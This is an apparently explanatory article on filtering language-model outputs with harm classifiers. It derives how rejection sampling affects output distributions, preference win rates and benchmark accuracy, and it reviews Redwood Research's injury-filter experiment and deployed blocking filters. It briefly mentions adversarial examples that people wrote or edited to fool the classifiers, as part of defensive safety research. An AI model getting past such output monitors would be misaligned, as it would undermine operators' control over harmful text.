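# Rejection sampling at deployment: does filtering a language model's outputs with a classifier cost quality or benchmark accuracy?

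## What is rejection sampling at deployment, and what would it mean for it to cost nothing?

Rejection sampling at deployment means filtering a language model's outputs before users see them. The language model generates a text, and a second model scores it for some fault, most often harmfulness. If the score is low enough, a program shows the text to the user. Otherwise, the program discards the text and samples another. Ball and Haupt (2026) write in *Don't Walk the Line* that this arrangement is attractive because the language model can stay broadly capable while its operators update the filter as their policies change. The open question is how large the drawbacks are. A filter that removes harmful text also removes some harmless text, and the remaining text may be duller, wrong more often, or slower to arrive.

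### Draw, score, accept or draw again

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The first stage of training teaches the model only to predict the next token. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a pretrained model, or a "base model" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. It hasn't been trained to follow instructions or to write what people prefer, so it continues whatever text it is given.

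The generator, the language model that proposes outputs, picks tokens at random, so the same prompt gives a different text on most runs. Rejection sampling depends on that variety. If the generator always picked the likeliest token, a second draw would produce the rejected output again.

The classifier is a separate trained model. It takes the prompt and an output and returns a number, here usually an estimate of the chance that the output is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold and rejects every output whose score reaches it. In Ball and Haupt's notation, with t(y) for the score of output y and τ for the threshold, the filter rejects when t(y) ≥ τ. A lower threshold is stricter. The loop then runs as follows:

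1. Draw one output from the generator for the user's prompt.
2. Score it with the classifier.
3. If the score is below the threshold, show the output and stop.
4. If not, discard the output and go back to step 1. After a fixed number of tries, give up and show a refusal or an error message.

*Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) describes the first three steps and the redraw in a filter that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, was building to keep physical injuries out of machine-written fan fiction. Redwood's online demonstration set the threshold at a 10% chance of injury, but Shlegeris warned that the classifier was extremely uncalibrated and that a score of 10% meant a much lower real chance. A threshold is therefore best treated as an adjustable setting rather than a real probability, and operators tune it by looking at what gets through.

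How often step 4 ends in failure depends on the acceptance rate, the probability that the classifier accepts one output drawn for a given prompt. With a limit of 20 tries, the program gives up in about one in a million runs if the rate is 50%, and in about 82% of runs if the rate is 1%. The rate varies by prompt, so a program that almost never gives up on recipes may give up constantly on battle scenes.

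A classifier can reject a harmless output (a false positive) or accept a harmful one (a false negative). One of Redwood's early classifiers accepted a story in which the narrator aims a gun at a man, pulls the trigger, and then remarks only that the shot had the expected effect. Lowering the threshold catches more such cases but also rejects more harmless outputs. Researchers measure how much a filter changes the generator's outputs as a whole using the KL divergence between the filtered and unfiltered distributions. This is expressed in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and is zero when the filter rejects nothing.

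### How best-of-n and blocking differ

An invented example shows how rejection sampling differs from similar methods. The prompt is the opening of a story, "The branch cracked under Mara's feet", and the operator wants no injuries. These are the next four outputs the generator would produce, each with a classifier's injury score and a second model's quality rating.

| Draw | Output | Injury score | Quality rating |
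|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She fell and broke her wrist on the roots. | 0.97 | 8 |
| 2 | She laughed until her ribs hurt. | 0.22 | 5 |
| 3 | She caught the branch above and hung on. | 0.03 | 6 |
| 4 | She dropped into the hay and lay looking at the sky. | 0.01 | 7 |

With a threshold of 0.05, rejection sampling discards draw 1, which describes an injury, and draw 2, which is a false positive. It then returns draw 3 and stops before making draw 4. With a threshold of 0.30, it would have returned draw 2. The loop returns the first acceptable output without comparing it to other acceptable ones.

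Best-of-n draws a fixed number of outputs, n, and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. With n = 4 and the quality rating as the score, it returns draw 1, which contains the broken wrist. If the operator ranks by low injury score instead, it returns draw 4. Best-of-n has no threshold, so it returns an output even when all four are bad. The scoring model is often a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, and selecting too strongly on them can stop true quality from rising or even lower it. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

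Blocking means stopping at the first rejection. The classifier rejects draw 1, and the user gets a refusal or another model's answer. None of the generator's text is used for Mara's story, although the classifier would have accepted draws 3 and 4.

"Rejection sampling" is also the name of a method for choosing training data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the term to computational statistics, where it means sampling from a hard distribution by drawing from an easy one and keeping only the draws that pass a check. In the training method, developers generate several outputs per prompt, rank them with a reward model, and train the original model further on the top ones. This changes the model, whereas rejection sampling at deployment leaves the model unchanged and selects from its outputs anew for each user.

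### "Performance-competitive" and "alignment tax"

People in AI safety who ask whether a precaution has drawbacks often ask whether the safe system is performance-competitive. The definition goes back at least to Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. Kokotajlo defined performance-competitiveness as how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals. He distinguished it from cost-competitiveness, which is about the expense of building and running the system, and date-competitiveness, which is about how soon it can exist. A brief search of the AI Alignment Forum suggested to him that writers who said just "competitive" usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both.

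Two months later, Hubinger (2020) distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He defined training competitiveness as whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness as whether the finished system would serve the uses that people want advanced AI for. He argued that competitiveness matters because building nothing is also safe, but doesn't improve on what would have happened by default.

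Writers continued to use "performance-competitive" loosely. Shlegeris called Redwood's loop "potentially performance-uncompetitive" because the generator and the classifier have to run repeatedly, but in Kokotajlo's scheme that is mainly a matter of cost. A narrower definition is more useful for judging a filter: the filtered system is performance-competitive if it does the intended task about as well as the same generator without the filter. Computation is counted separately.

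"Alignment tax" is the broader term. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it to include developer time, extra computation and decreased performance. In its best case, "no tax", the aligned system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. The earliest use cited in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is a talk on 29 August 2019 by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularising it. Yudkowsky had written about the development time that alignment adds by February 2017, in a piece on the reading list in EA Forum's *Alignment tax*.

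In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, separated the performance a model loses through alignment from the development effort and the delay before release. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 (generating two responses and keeping the better one) to match the original model, the tax is 100%, because it uses twice the computation.

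### Four costs that a filter can have

Readers may like the filtered text less. Researchers usually measure this by win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the filtered system's output to an unfiltered one for the same prompt. A tie counts as half a win, and 50% means no difference. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports a Redwood experiment that used this measure and found that a strict filter left human preference almost unchanged.

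A filtered system may also get fewer answers right. A benchmark measures accuracy as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, such as arithmetic problems or exam questions. The system may also leave some prompts unanswered because the loop ran out of tries. Filtering takes more computation too, because every discarded draw takes as much work as one that somebody reads, and the classifier has to run on all of them. Operators can trade some of these drawbacks for others. A higher limit on tries leaves fewer prompts unanswered but uses more computation, while a laxer threshold reduces both unanswered prompts and computation but lets more harm through.

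A good win rate does not show that filtering preserves accuracy. Redwood's raters judged how reasonable a sentence seemed as the next one in a story, which has no correct continuation. On a question about chemistry or law, a rater who does not know the subject may well prefer a wrong answer if it is written more fluently than the correct one.

An average win rate can hide a loss in quality even if the raters are perfect. Suppose that 2% of prompts concern chemistry and that a filter leaves only useless answers to them, while the other 98% are unaffected. Raters prefer the unfiltered output every time on chemistry and split evenly elsewhere, so the filtered output's win rate is 49%. An experimenter would need roughly 10,000 comparisons for that one-point gap to equal two standard errors, even though accuracy in chemistry could be zero. Shlegeris faced a similar problem when choosing prompts.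 Fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so a quality score averaged over random excerpts would mostly have tested the filter on text where it had nothing to remove.

Training can make people prefer a model's outputs while lowering its benchmark accuracy. Leike reports that raters on average preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained to follow instructions, to the 175-billion-parameter pretrained GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Yet while training the first InstructGPT, OpenAI saw scores fall on some standard question-answering and translation benchmarks, and mixing pretraining data back in recovered most but not all of the loss. Preference and accuracy can therefore diverge, but this case doesn't show whether filtering makes them diverge, because training changes the probabilities of all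 outputs while a filter can only remove some. A public exchange in 2022 was about whether benchmark performance would hold up under Redwood's kind of filter as well as preference had.

### Deployed filters in 2026

Most models that people use in 2026 have been developed well beyond pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train the base model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, then build it into a larger system that may include a filter on inputs or outputs. Redwood's generator was also trained further, but only on more stories.

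Today's filters usually block what they flag. Ball and Haupt describe the common pattern as a classifier that screens each candidate output and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its documentation for developers building on Claude models, describes a similar procedure. When a classifier declines a request, the developer receives a refusal, usually with a label for the policy area, either before any output or partway through it. Developers can have the request pass automatically to a fallback model. They may name up to three, which the system tries in order, and each must differ from the model first requested. On some models, a few higher-risk requests are blocked without a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

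The reasons for blocking instead of resampling are probably partly practical. Chat systems display text as the model generates it, so they can't replace a paragraph unnoticed once the user has begun to read it. Many classifiers also screen the user's request, which resampling doesn't change.

A false positive does more harm under this arrangement, because blocking withholds the generator's answer altogether, whereas rejection sampling would draw another. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, knowing that many were harmless. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more precise rules, and in its own tests the number of biology queries sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

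Developers report the effects of blocking as added refusals and computation. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews how the large laboratories screen traffic, cites Anthropic's figures for its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic data generated from written rules. These filters raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares later versions on refusals, computation and resistance to attack. None of these measures is a win rate or a benchmark score. But with blocking, any complete output that passes is the one the generator would have shown anyway, so preference or accuracy can fall only on the prompts that the filter stops.

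## What does a filter do to the distribution of outputs?

For a given prompt, a generator assigns a probability to every possible output. A filter sets some of those probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. This is enough to derive how far the distribution of filtered outputs can move from the unfiltered one, how low the win rate can fall, and when accuracy rises or drops. The derivations below assume that draws are independent, that the classifier always gives the same text the same score, and that sampling can continue until an output passes, except where the number of tries is limited.

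### Filtering conditions the generator on acceptance

Suppose the generator has only three continuations in the earlier example of Mara on her breaking branch. She hangs on with probability 0.40, lands in the hay with probability 0.21 and breaks her wrist with probability 0.39. The classifier rejects the broken wrist, so the acceptance rate A is 0.61.

The loop returns "hangs on" at the first draw with probability 0.40, at the second, after one rejection, with probability 0.39 × 0.40, and so on. These terms add up to 0.40/0.61, or about 0.66. The same sum for the hay is 0.21/0.61, or about 0.34. Filtering divides each surviving probability by A, so hanging on is still about 1.9 times as likely as the hay. Statisticians call the resulting distribution the generator's distribution conditioned on acceptance, and Ziegler and colleagues define Redwood's filtered system the same way. Limiting the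 number of tries doesn't change these proportions and only adds a chance that the loop returns nothing.

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the filtered distribution, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. With an acceptance rate of A, that ratio is 1/A for every output the loop can return, so the divergence is ln(1/A), or −ln A. Rejecting 2% of outputs gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, rejecting 39% gives 0.5, and rejecting 90% gives 2.3.

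The same ratio limits side effects, because if no single output becomes more than 1/A times as likely, no type of output does either. Suppose 10% of unfiltered continuations have a dull ending, which the classifier wasn't trained to notice. At an acceptance rate of 0.61, at most 16.4% of filtered continuations will have one.

Many other procedures would also keep out the broken wrist, such as a program that prints the hay sentence every time. But rejection sampling yields the distribution closest to the original, in KL divergence, among all those that never break the rule, as *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) explains. For any distribution r confined to accepted outputs, the divergence of r from the original equals its divergence from the conditioned distribution plus −ln A. Since −ln A is the same for every r and the other term is never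 negative, the total is smallest when r is the conditioned distribution.

Kim and colleagues contrast filtering with deleting a forbidden word from the model's options at each step of writing, which also enforces the rule but produces a different distribution. Suppose a hypothetical generator opens half its stories with a battle and half with a picnic, and the word "blood" follows in 90% of the battles and 10% of the picnics. Filtering whole stories leaves 10% battles and 90% picnics, with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original distribution. Deleting "blood" as an option keeps the openings at half and half, but makes bloodless battles ten times as common as before, and the divergence is 1.20 nats. An operator may still prefer deletion, because filtering removes most of the battles and usually replaces a bloody battle with a picnic rather than a bloodless battle.

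Acceptance rates also vary between prompts, which makes published rejection rates easy to misread. During classifier training, Ziegler and colleagues set thresholds that gave a KL divergence of 0.5, because an early check had found no significant loss of quality at that level. For the final evaluation they chose thresholds from human comparisons instead. These rejected about 30% of random continuations but 50–60% of the continuations drawn during rejection sampling. Both figures can be right, because rejection sampling draws more often on prompts with low acceptance rates. For example, if nine prompts in ten have an acceptance rate of 0.77 and the tenth has a rate of 0.10, one draw per prompt gives a rejection rate of 30%. Rejection sampling needs an average of about 1.3 draws on each of the nine prompts and 10 on the tenth, so about 54% of its draws are rejected. The KL divergence averaged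 over these prompts is 0.47 nats, whereas calculating it from the overall acceptance rate, as −ln 0.70, gives 0.36.

### How low the win rate can go

Suppose that a rater compares a filtered output with an unfiltered one for the same prompt. With probability A, the unfiltered output happens to be one that the classifier would have accepted. Both texts are then independent draws from the same conditioned distribution, so the filtered one wins half the time, counting ties as half. With probability 1 − A, the unfiltered output is one that the classifier would have rejected. Write w for how often an accepted output beats a rejected one. Then

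win rate = A/2 + (1 − A)w.

A filter that rejects 2% of outputs has A = 0.98. If every output it rejects is better than every output it accepts, w is zero and the win rate is 49%. If every output it rejects is worse, the win rate is 51%. Any filter with this rejection rate must fall within that range, however well or badly its classifier selects outputs, so a win rate of 49% or 50% is very weak evidence that the classifier selects well.

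The range of possible win rates widens as the filter gets stricter. With 30% of outputs rejected, the win rate could lie anywhere from 35% to 65%, and a w of 0.45 would put it at 48.5%. Redwood's finding that preference barely changed is informative because its filter was strict enough that the win rate would have fallen well below 50% if the rejected continuations had been the good ones.

Over many prompts, the formula still works with average rates if w is averaged over rejected outputs, which gives prompts with more rejections more weight. The formula doesn't apply to blocking. Suppose again that A = 0.70, that accepted and rejected outputs are equally good, and that raters always prefer a real continuation to a refusal. Rejection sampling then has a win rate of 50%. Blocking shows a real continuation only 70% of the time and wins half of those comparisons, so its win rate is 35%.

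### What happens to accuracy on one question

On a question with an answer key, outputs are either correct or wrong. Let a be the probability that the generator answers correctly, s the acceptance rate of its correct answers and t the acceptance rate of its wrong ones. One draw is correct and accepted with probability a·s, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − a)·t. The loop returns the first accepted answer, so

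accuracy after filtering = a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·t).

Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time, and the classifier accepts 70% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. This might happen if correct answers contain more technical detail, which looks more dangerous. Accepted correct answers then make up 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of all outputs, and accepted wrong answers make up 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. Filtering therefore lowers accuracy from 60% to 0.42/0.74, or about 57%, among the accepted answers.

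Equivalently, filtering multiplies the odds (the number of correct answers per wrong one) by s/t, which takes them from 1.5 to 1.31 in the example. Only this ratio matters, so a filter that rejects 90% of both correct and wrong answers leaves accuracy at 60%. Filtering raises accuracy if s is larger than t, and developers who want better answers use classifiers trained to do this.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula that also covers a limit on the number of draws. If at most N draws are allowed and returning no answer counts as a failure, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy with unlimited draws multiplied by 1 − (1 − A)^N, where A is again the overall acceptance rate, here 0.74. Blocking is the case where N = 1.

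| Draws allowed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 (blocking) | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| 3 | 56% | 42% | 2% |
| No limit | 57% | 43% | 0% |

A second draw recovers most of what blocking loses. But blocking shows the fewest wrong answers, 32% compared with 43% for unlimited resampling. A benchmark that scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer doesn't measure this advantage, but it might matter to a user who would rather have no medical advice than bad advice.

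Iyengar tested the effect of filtering on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix. The filter was a language model that judged whether each proposed fix was correct. With one attempt per bug, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A harm filter has a different purpose, but wrongly rejecting a correct answer lowers the score in the same way.

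### Why pooled rates mislead

Benchmark results usually come as totals over many questions, and it is tempting to put the total acceptance rates of correct and wrong answers into the formula. This can give an entirely false result. Consider a test with two questions:

- The generator answers the easy question correctly 90% of the time, and the classifier accepts 90% of all answers to it, correct or wrong.
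- The generator answers the hard question correctly 30% of the time, and the classifier accepts 30% of all answers to it, correct or wrong.

On each question s equals t, so resampling doesn't change accuracy, and the average stays at 60%. But pooling the answers makes the classifier seem to accept 75% of correct answers and only 37.5% of wrong ones, and from those rates the formula predicts that accuracy will rise to 75%. If the classifier had instead accepted 30% of answers to the easy question and 90% to the hard one, the formula would have predicted a fall to 45% from the pooled rates, although accuracy would still have been 60%.

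The error comes from weighting. A pool of accepted answers contains more answers from questions where acceptance is common, whereas rejection sampling returns one answer per question, however many draws that takes. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for the same problem when estimating how often injuries got past their filter, because counting injuries among accepted continuations would have given too little weight to prompts where acceptance was rare. They estimated each prompt's acceptance rate from 100 continuations, then weighted the prompt by one divided by that rate.

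Pooling also gives wrong predictions on real data. Iyengar used published verdicts by eight language models on candidate answers to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to calculate how much a system would gain by taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one. With 16 candidates per question, the measured gain was 3.3 percentage points. Pooled rates predicted a gain of 7.3 points, while separate rates for each question predicted 3.3. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, which pooled rates don't account for.

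Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) deliberately use a pooled figure in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* Their measure, "verifier gain", is the classifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) over a whole dataset, minus the generator's accuracy. They note that with unlimited resampling, accuracy approaches this precision. When they ran rejection sampling on 144 pairs of models, verifier gain correlated with the measured gain more strongly at ten attempts than at three. So it seems useful for ranking pairs of models. But a correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size, which is what matters for judging whether a safety filter lowers accuracy by one point or not at all.

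### When nothing acceptable exists

If the classifier rejects every answer to a question, both s and t are zero and the accuracy formula becomes zero divided by zero. The result then depends on what the program does when it stops sampling. Redwood's program returned an empty continuation after 100 failed draws, and Ziegler and colleagues counted it as a loss. Lu and colleagues stopped at ten attempts and kept the last one. That helps the accuracy score, since the last attempt may well be correct, but a harm filter built this way would show users text it had rejected.

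A filter that rejects every answer to some questions can lower a benchmark score even if it is harmless on the rest. If the generator is right 60% of the time on every question and the filter rejects all answers to 2% of the questions, accuracy falls from 60% to 58.8%.

The result is worse for the user when the classifier rejects only the correct answers. For example, the answer to a toxicology question might be the name of a poison, and the classifier might reject any text that names it. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time, and the classifier passes none of the correct answers (s = 0) and 80% of the wrong ones (t = 0.80). The loop discards every correct answer and returns a wrong one after 12.5 draws on average, so filtered accuracy is zero. Blocking would have refused 92% of the time and shown a wrong answer the other 8%, so most users would at least know they hadn't been given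 an answer.

### A bound on loss, and what it misses

Researchers often evaluate a language model by its loss per token on text written by people. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, divided by the number of tokens, and lower is better. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) proves that filtering can hardly affect this loss, provided that the filter gives every text some chance of getting through.

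In their version of rejection sampling, the loop always accepts a text that passes the classifier and accepts a text that fails with a small probability e. The proof is short:

1. Let p(x) be the probability of text x under the generator, and c(x) the probability that the filter accepts it. The filtered system produces x with probability p(x)·c(x)/Z, where Z is the overall acceptance rate.
2. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot make the result smaller. And c(x) is at least e for every text. The filtered probability is therefore at least e·p(x).
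3. Take negative logarithms and divide by the number of tokens, n. The loss per token rises by at most −(ln e)/n.

If every text has at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance and a document is 100 tokens long, filtering can raise the loss by at most 1.386/100, or about 0.014 nats per token. For comparison, Welbl and colleagues' model had a loss of about 2.4 nats per token, and a model with less than a third as many parameters had a loss about 0.25 nats higher. The bound is small because the filter lowers a document's probability only once, as a whole, and the calculation spreads that penalty over all its tokens. Even if the minimum chance of acceptance were one in a hundred million, the loss could rise by at most 0.18 nats per token for a 100-token document and 0.018 for a 1,000-token one.

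An ordinary threshold filter always rejects some texts, so for those texts e is zero and the bound is infinite. The actual loss can be infinite too, because the filtered system gives rejected texts a probability of zero, and one such text in a test set makes the average loss infinite. On accepted texts the loss goes down slightly, by −(ln A)/n, because filtering divides their probabilities by A. Redwood's filter was of this type, so the bound places no limit on its loss.

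Welbl and colleagues conclude from their bound that a large rise in loss for some group of texts can demonstrate bias, but a small rise doesn't rule it out. The bound applies to any classifier, even one that flags every text mentioning a female actor as toxic, which is their example. Suppose that 5% of a generator's texts mention female actors, that each is 500 tokens long, and that e is 0.01. Filtering reduces such texts from one in 20 outputs to about one in 1,900, but raises their loss per token by only 0.009 nats. A researcher who looked only at the loss would probably attribute that change to noise. Welbl and colleagues also measured losses for texts about different groups of people under real filters.

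A mean KL divergence, like an average win rate, can hide the loss of a topic. A filter that rejects 39% of outputs on every prompt has a mean of 0.5 nats, and readers may never notice the filtering. A filter that accepts every output on 95% of prompts but only one in 22,000 on the remaining 5% has the same mean, and that 5% could be all the questions about medicines.

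## Do people like filtered text as much as unfiltered text?

A filter that rejects 30% of outputs could have a win rate anywhere from 35% to 65%, so human ratings are needed to measure a real filter's win rate. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research collected such ratings in 2022. Their filtered system had a win rate of 49.2% to 49.6% against the unfiltered generator, depending on the classifier. The researchers had set the threshold to produce a loss of about this small size, so the more informative result is how strict the filter could be before reaching it.

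### The story task and the two models

The system read three sentences from a story and had to write a fourth in which nobody was injured and no existing injury got worse. The excerpts came from an archive of about 300 GB of fan fiction (amateur stories, usually about characters from existing books, films or games). Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. The choice to rule out injuries was arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a rule that non-experts could apply easily and a task that small models could do acceptably well.

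The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a pretrained model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Redwood trained it further on only the first few files of the archive in alphabetical order, which were mostly stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. According to Redwood Research's first description of the project, when a narrator was about to give his name, the generator wrote "Alex" about 70% of the time. Each continuation was at most 32 tokens and normally ended at the first full stop.

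The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 304 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the generator. It was trained on 166,210 labelled examples, roughly 10% of them injuries. Labellers could answer "Unsure", and Redwood counted those answers as injuries in training to make the classifier more cautious. Redwood trained four versions, three of them partly on examples that people had written or edited to fool earlier versions. Training on these examples doubled the time people needed to find new failures but made no measurable difference on ordinary stories.

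### Reusing one set of human ratings

Collecting new ratings for every classifier at every threshold would have been slow. Ziegler and colleagues instead collected one set of ratings of unfiltered text and used it to simulate any filter they liked:

1. For each prompt, draw between 4 and 100 pairs of continuations from the unfiltered generator. Prompts that rarely produce low-scoring continuations get more pairs.
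2. Ask a contractor which continuation in each pair is better, or whether they are equally good.
3. Score all the continuations with the classifier, and keep those that score below the threshold.
4. For each prompt, calculate the share of comparisons that the kept continuations won. If the filter kept none, the share is zero. Then average over all prompts.

This works because a kept continuation is a sample from the filtered distribution, and the continuation paired with it is an independent sample from the unfiltered one. Only the last two steps depend on the classifier and threshold, and a computer can repeat them quickly.

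Suppose a contractor has judged four pairs of continuations for the story of Mara on her branch. The scores and preferences are invented.

| Pair | Score of first | Score of second | Contractor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0300 | second |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | second |
| 3 | 0.4000 | 0.0010 | second |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0900 | first |

A threshold of 0.003 keeps five continuations, three of which won their comparisons, so the estimated win rate for this prompt is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.0018 removes the winner of pair 4, and the estimate falls to 50%. At 0.0006, only the first continuation of pair 1 remains, and it lost, so the estimate is 0%. The estimate from one prompt is very noisy, but the average over many prompts shows how the win rate changes as the filter gets stricter.

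The researchers then chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed entirely above 48%. This gave thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021, around 50 times stricter than the 10% threshold in Redwood's early online demonstration. Under this rule, the threshold depends partly on how many ratings the researchers collected. More ratings would have narrowed the confidence interval and allowed a stricter filter, even if people's preferences had been the same.

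### Results on 5,000 prompts

Ziegler and colleagues then checked the chosen thresholds with new ratings. For each classifier, they took 5,000 random story excerpts and drew one filtered and one unfiltered continuation per excerpt. If the classifier also accepted the unfiltered continuation, they recorded a tie without asking a rater, because neither system has an advantage on average in that case. If the classifier accepted none of 100 continuations for a prompt, they counted it as a loss for the filtered system.

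Since about 70% of unfiltered continuations passed, contractors judged only around 1,400 pairs per classifier. The automatic ties also reduced the margin of error to about 0.7 percentage points. It would have been about 1.4 points if contractors had judged all 5,000 pairs and rarely called a tie.

| Classifier's training data | Win rate | Prompts without an answer | False positives | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Injury rate after filtering |
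|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled stories only | 49.3% ± 0.71 | 4 | 25.5% | 2 | 0.0030% |
| + examples written by hand | 49.6% ± 0.72 | 3 | 27.0% | 3 | 0.0049% |
| + automatic paraphrases of them | 49.2% ± 0.73 | 9 | 27.8% | 2 | 0.0034% |
| + examples edited with software help | 49.4% ± 0.67 | 13 | 24.5% | 2 | 0.0022% |

The filter rejected about 30% of random continuations according to the longer version of the paper, but about 25% according to the version that Ziegler and colleagues published at NeurIPS. Adding the injuries caught to the false positives gives a rejection rate of 26% to 30%, depending on the classifier.

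During rejection sampling, the classifiers rejected 50–60% of draws, or 2 to 2.5 draws per prompt on average, because the loop draws most often on prompts where acceptance is rare. Redwood Research's May 2022 announcement reported that the classifier rejected over half of the proposed completions and that raters preferred the unfiltered ones only about 51% of the time. Both statements are correct, but together they make the result sound stronger than it is, because only the 26–30% of prompts where the classifier rejected the unfiltered continuation could move the win rate away from 50%.

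Filtering with the first classifier cut the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. The lower figure is based on two missed injuries in a test set of 100,033 continuations, and its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the true uncertainty was larger, because the test could easily have missed a few failures on prompts where the classifier rarely accepts a continuation, and those failures count most in the estimate. One of the two missed injuries was a borderline case in which a speaker advises someone to remember a past life, which technically implies that a person once died.

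### What a 49% win rate shows

Ziegler and colleagues chose the classifier's threshold to give a win rate of around 49%, and they described the final evaluation as only a check that they had hit that target. The final ratings were therefore unlikely to be very different. With a worse classifier, they would have chosen a more lenient threshold, and the win rate would still have been about 49%.

The experiment found that the filter could reject more than a quarter of all continuations before the win rate fell that far. The worst possible filter would lower the win rate by the same amount after rejecting just 2%.

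The rejected continuations differed little in quality from the accepted ones, though raters slightly preferred the rejected text. Let w be the probability that an accepted continuation beats a rejected one. With 30% rejected and a win rate of 49.4%, the win-rate formula gives 0.494 = 0.35 + 0.30w, so w is about 48%. Using each classifier's own rejection rate gives values between 47% and 49%.

This small loss is probably real. The confidence interval includes 50% for three of the classifiers and ends at 49.93% for the fourth. The paper's appendix lists 29 prompts that went unanswered across the four tests, with no repeats, which suggests that each classifier was tested on a different sample of prompts. If so, the four results can be averaged, giving 49.4% with a margin of about 0.35 points, so the whole interval is below 50%.

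Unanswered prompts account for little of the shortfall in win rate. The worst classifier left 13 of 5,000 prompts unanswered, and counting these as losses instead of ties lowers its win rate by 0.13 percentage points, out of a total shortfall of 0.6 points. For the other classifiers, the effect is between 0.03 and 0.09 points.

The unanswered prompts show where this kind of filter has trouble. Some made an injury almost unavoidable, such as one in which tens of thousands of volts are passing through a character's body. Others were harmless, including a recipe for a magic potion, a fishing trip, and a passage about eye pigment. Two read like entries from a medical encyclopedia. Such passages are rare in fan fiction, so they barely affect the average, but the same classifier might leave many more prompts unanswered on medical text.

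### Harmless rejections and real injuries

The filter rejected about ten harmless continuations for every injury it caught. One of them was "He stated that it didn't hurt, so they continued to practice." The win rate hardly changed despite this false positive rate of 25%, because the loop replaced each rejected sentence with another that raters liked about as much.

In an interview with Filan (2022) in episode *17* of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Ziegler said the team measured win rates because it needed some measure of quality, since a classifier that rejects everything is perfectly safe. He thought human preference was a better-motivated measure than the false positive rate. Filan agreed that it was closer to the task, which was writing stories. They also discussed it as a measure of the alignment tax.

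Ziegler and colleagues didn't report separate ratings for harmless and injurious rejections, so it isn't clear whether the lost 0.6 points came from the false positives or from the injuries. The injuries could explain the whole loss if raters had no preference between accepted continuations and harmless rejected ones, but preferred an injurious continuation to its replacement about 70% of the time. That preference is plausible, since a sword fight in which nobody gets hurt can seem unrealistic. The loss would then come from the rule itself and not from the classifier's mistakes, and text filtered by a perfect classifier that rejected only injuries would still have had a win rate of about 49.5%.

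The total could also hide heavy losses on violent scenes. A commenter on Redwood's first description predicted that non-violent continuations would consistently seem unrealistic on prompts that call for violence. If filtered text lost every comparison on 1.2% of prompts, that would produce the whole shortfall. Shlegeris had considered testing on excerpts that led to an injury in the original story, which would have shown whether this was happening, but the final evaluation used random excerpts.

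### How reliable were the ratings?

Careless raters can make a filter look better than it is, because if they choose at random, the win rate comes out at 50% however much the filter has damaged quality. A commenter on Redwood's announcement asked how the researchers knew their raters hadn't been careless. Ziegler, who posts as dmz, replied that the labelling company had run its own audits and that the researchers had checked 100 random comparisons from an earlier round. They disagreed with the contractors on 5, and another 10 seemed borderline. In 4 of the 5 disagreements, one side had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

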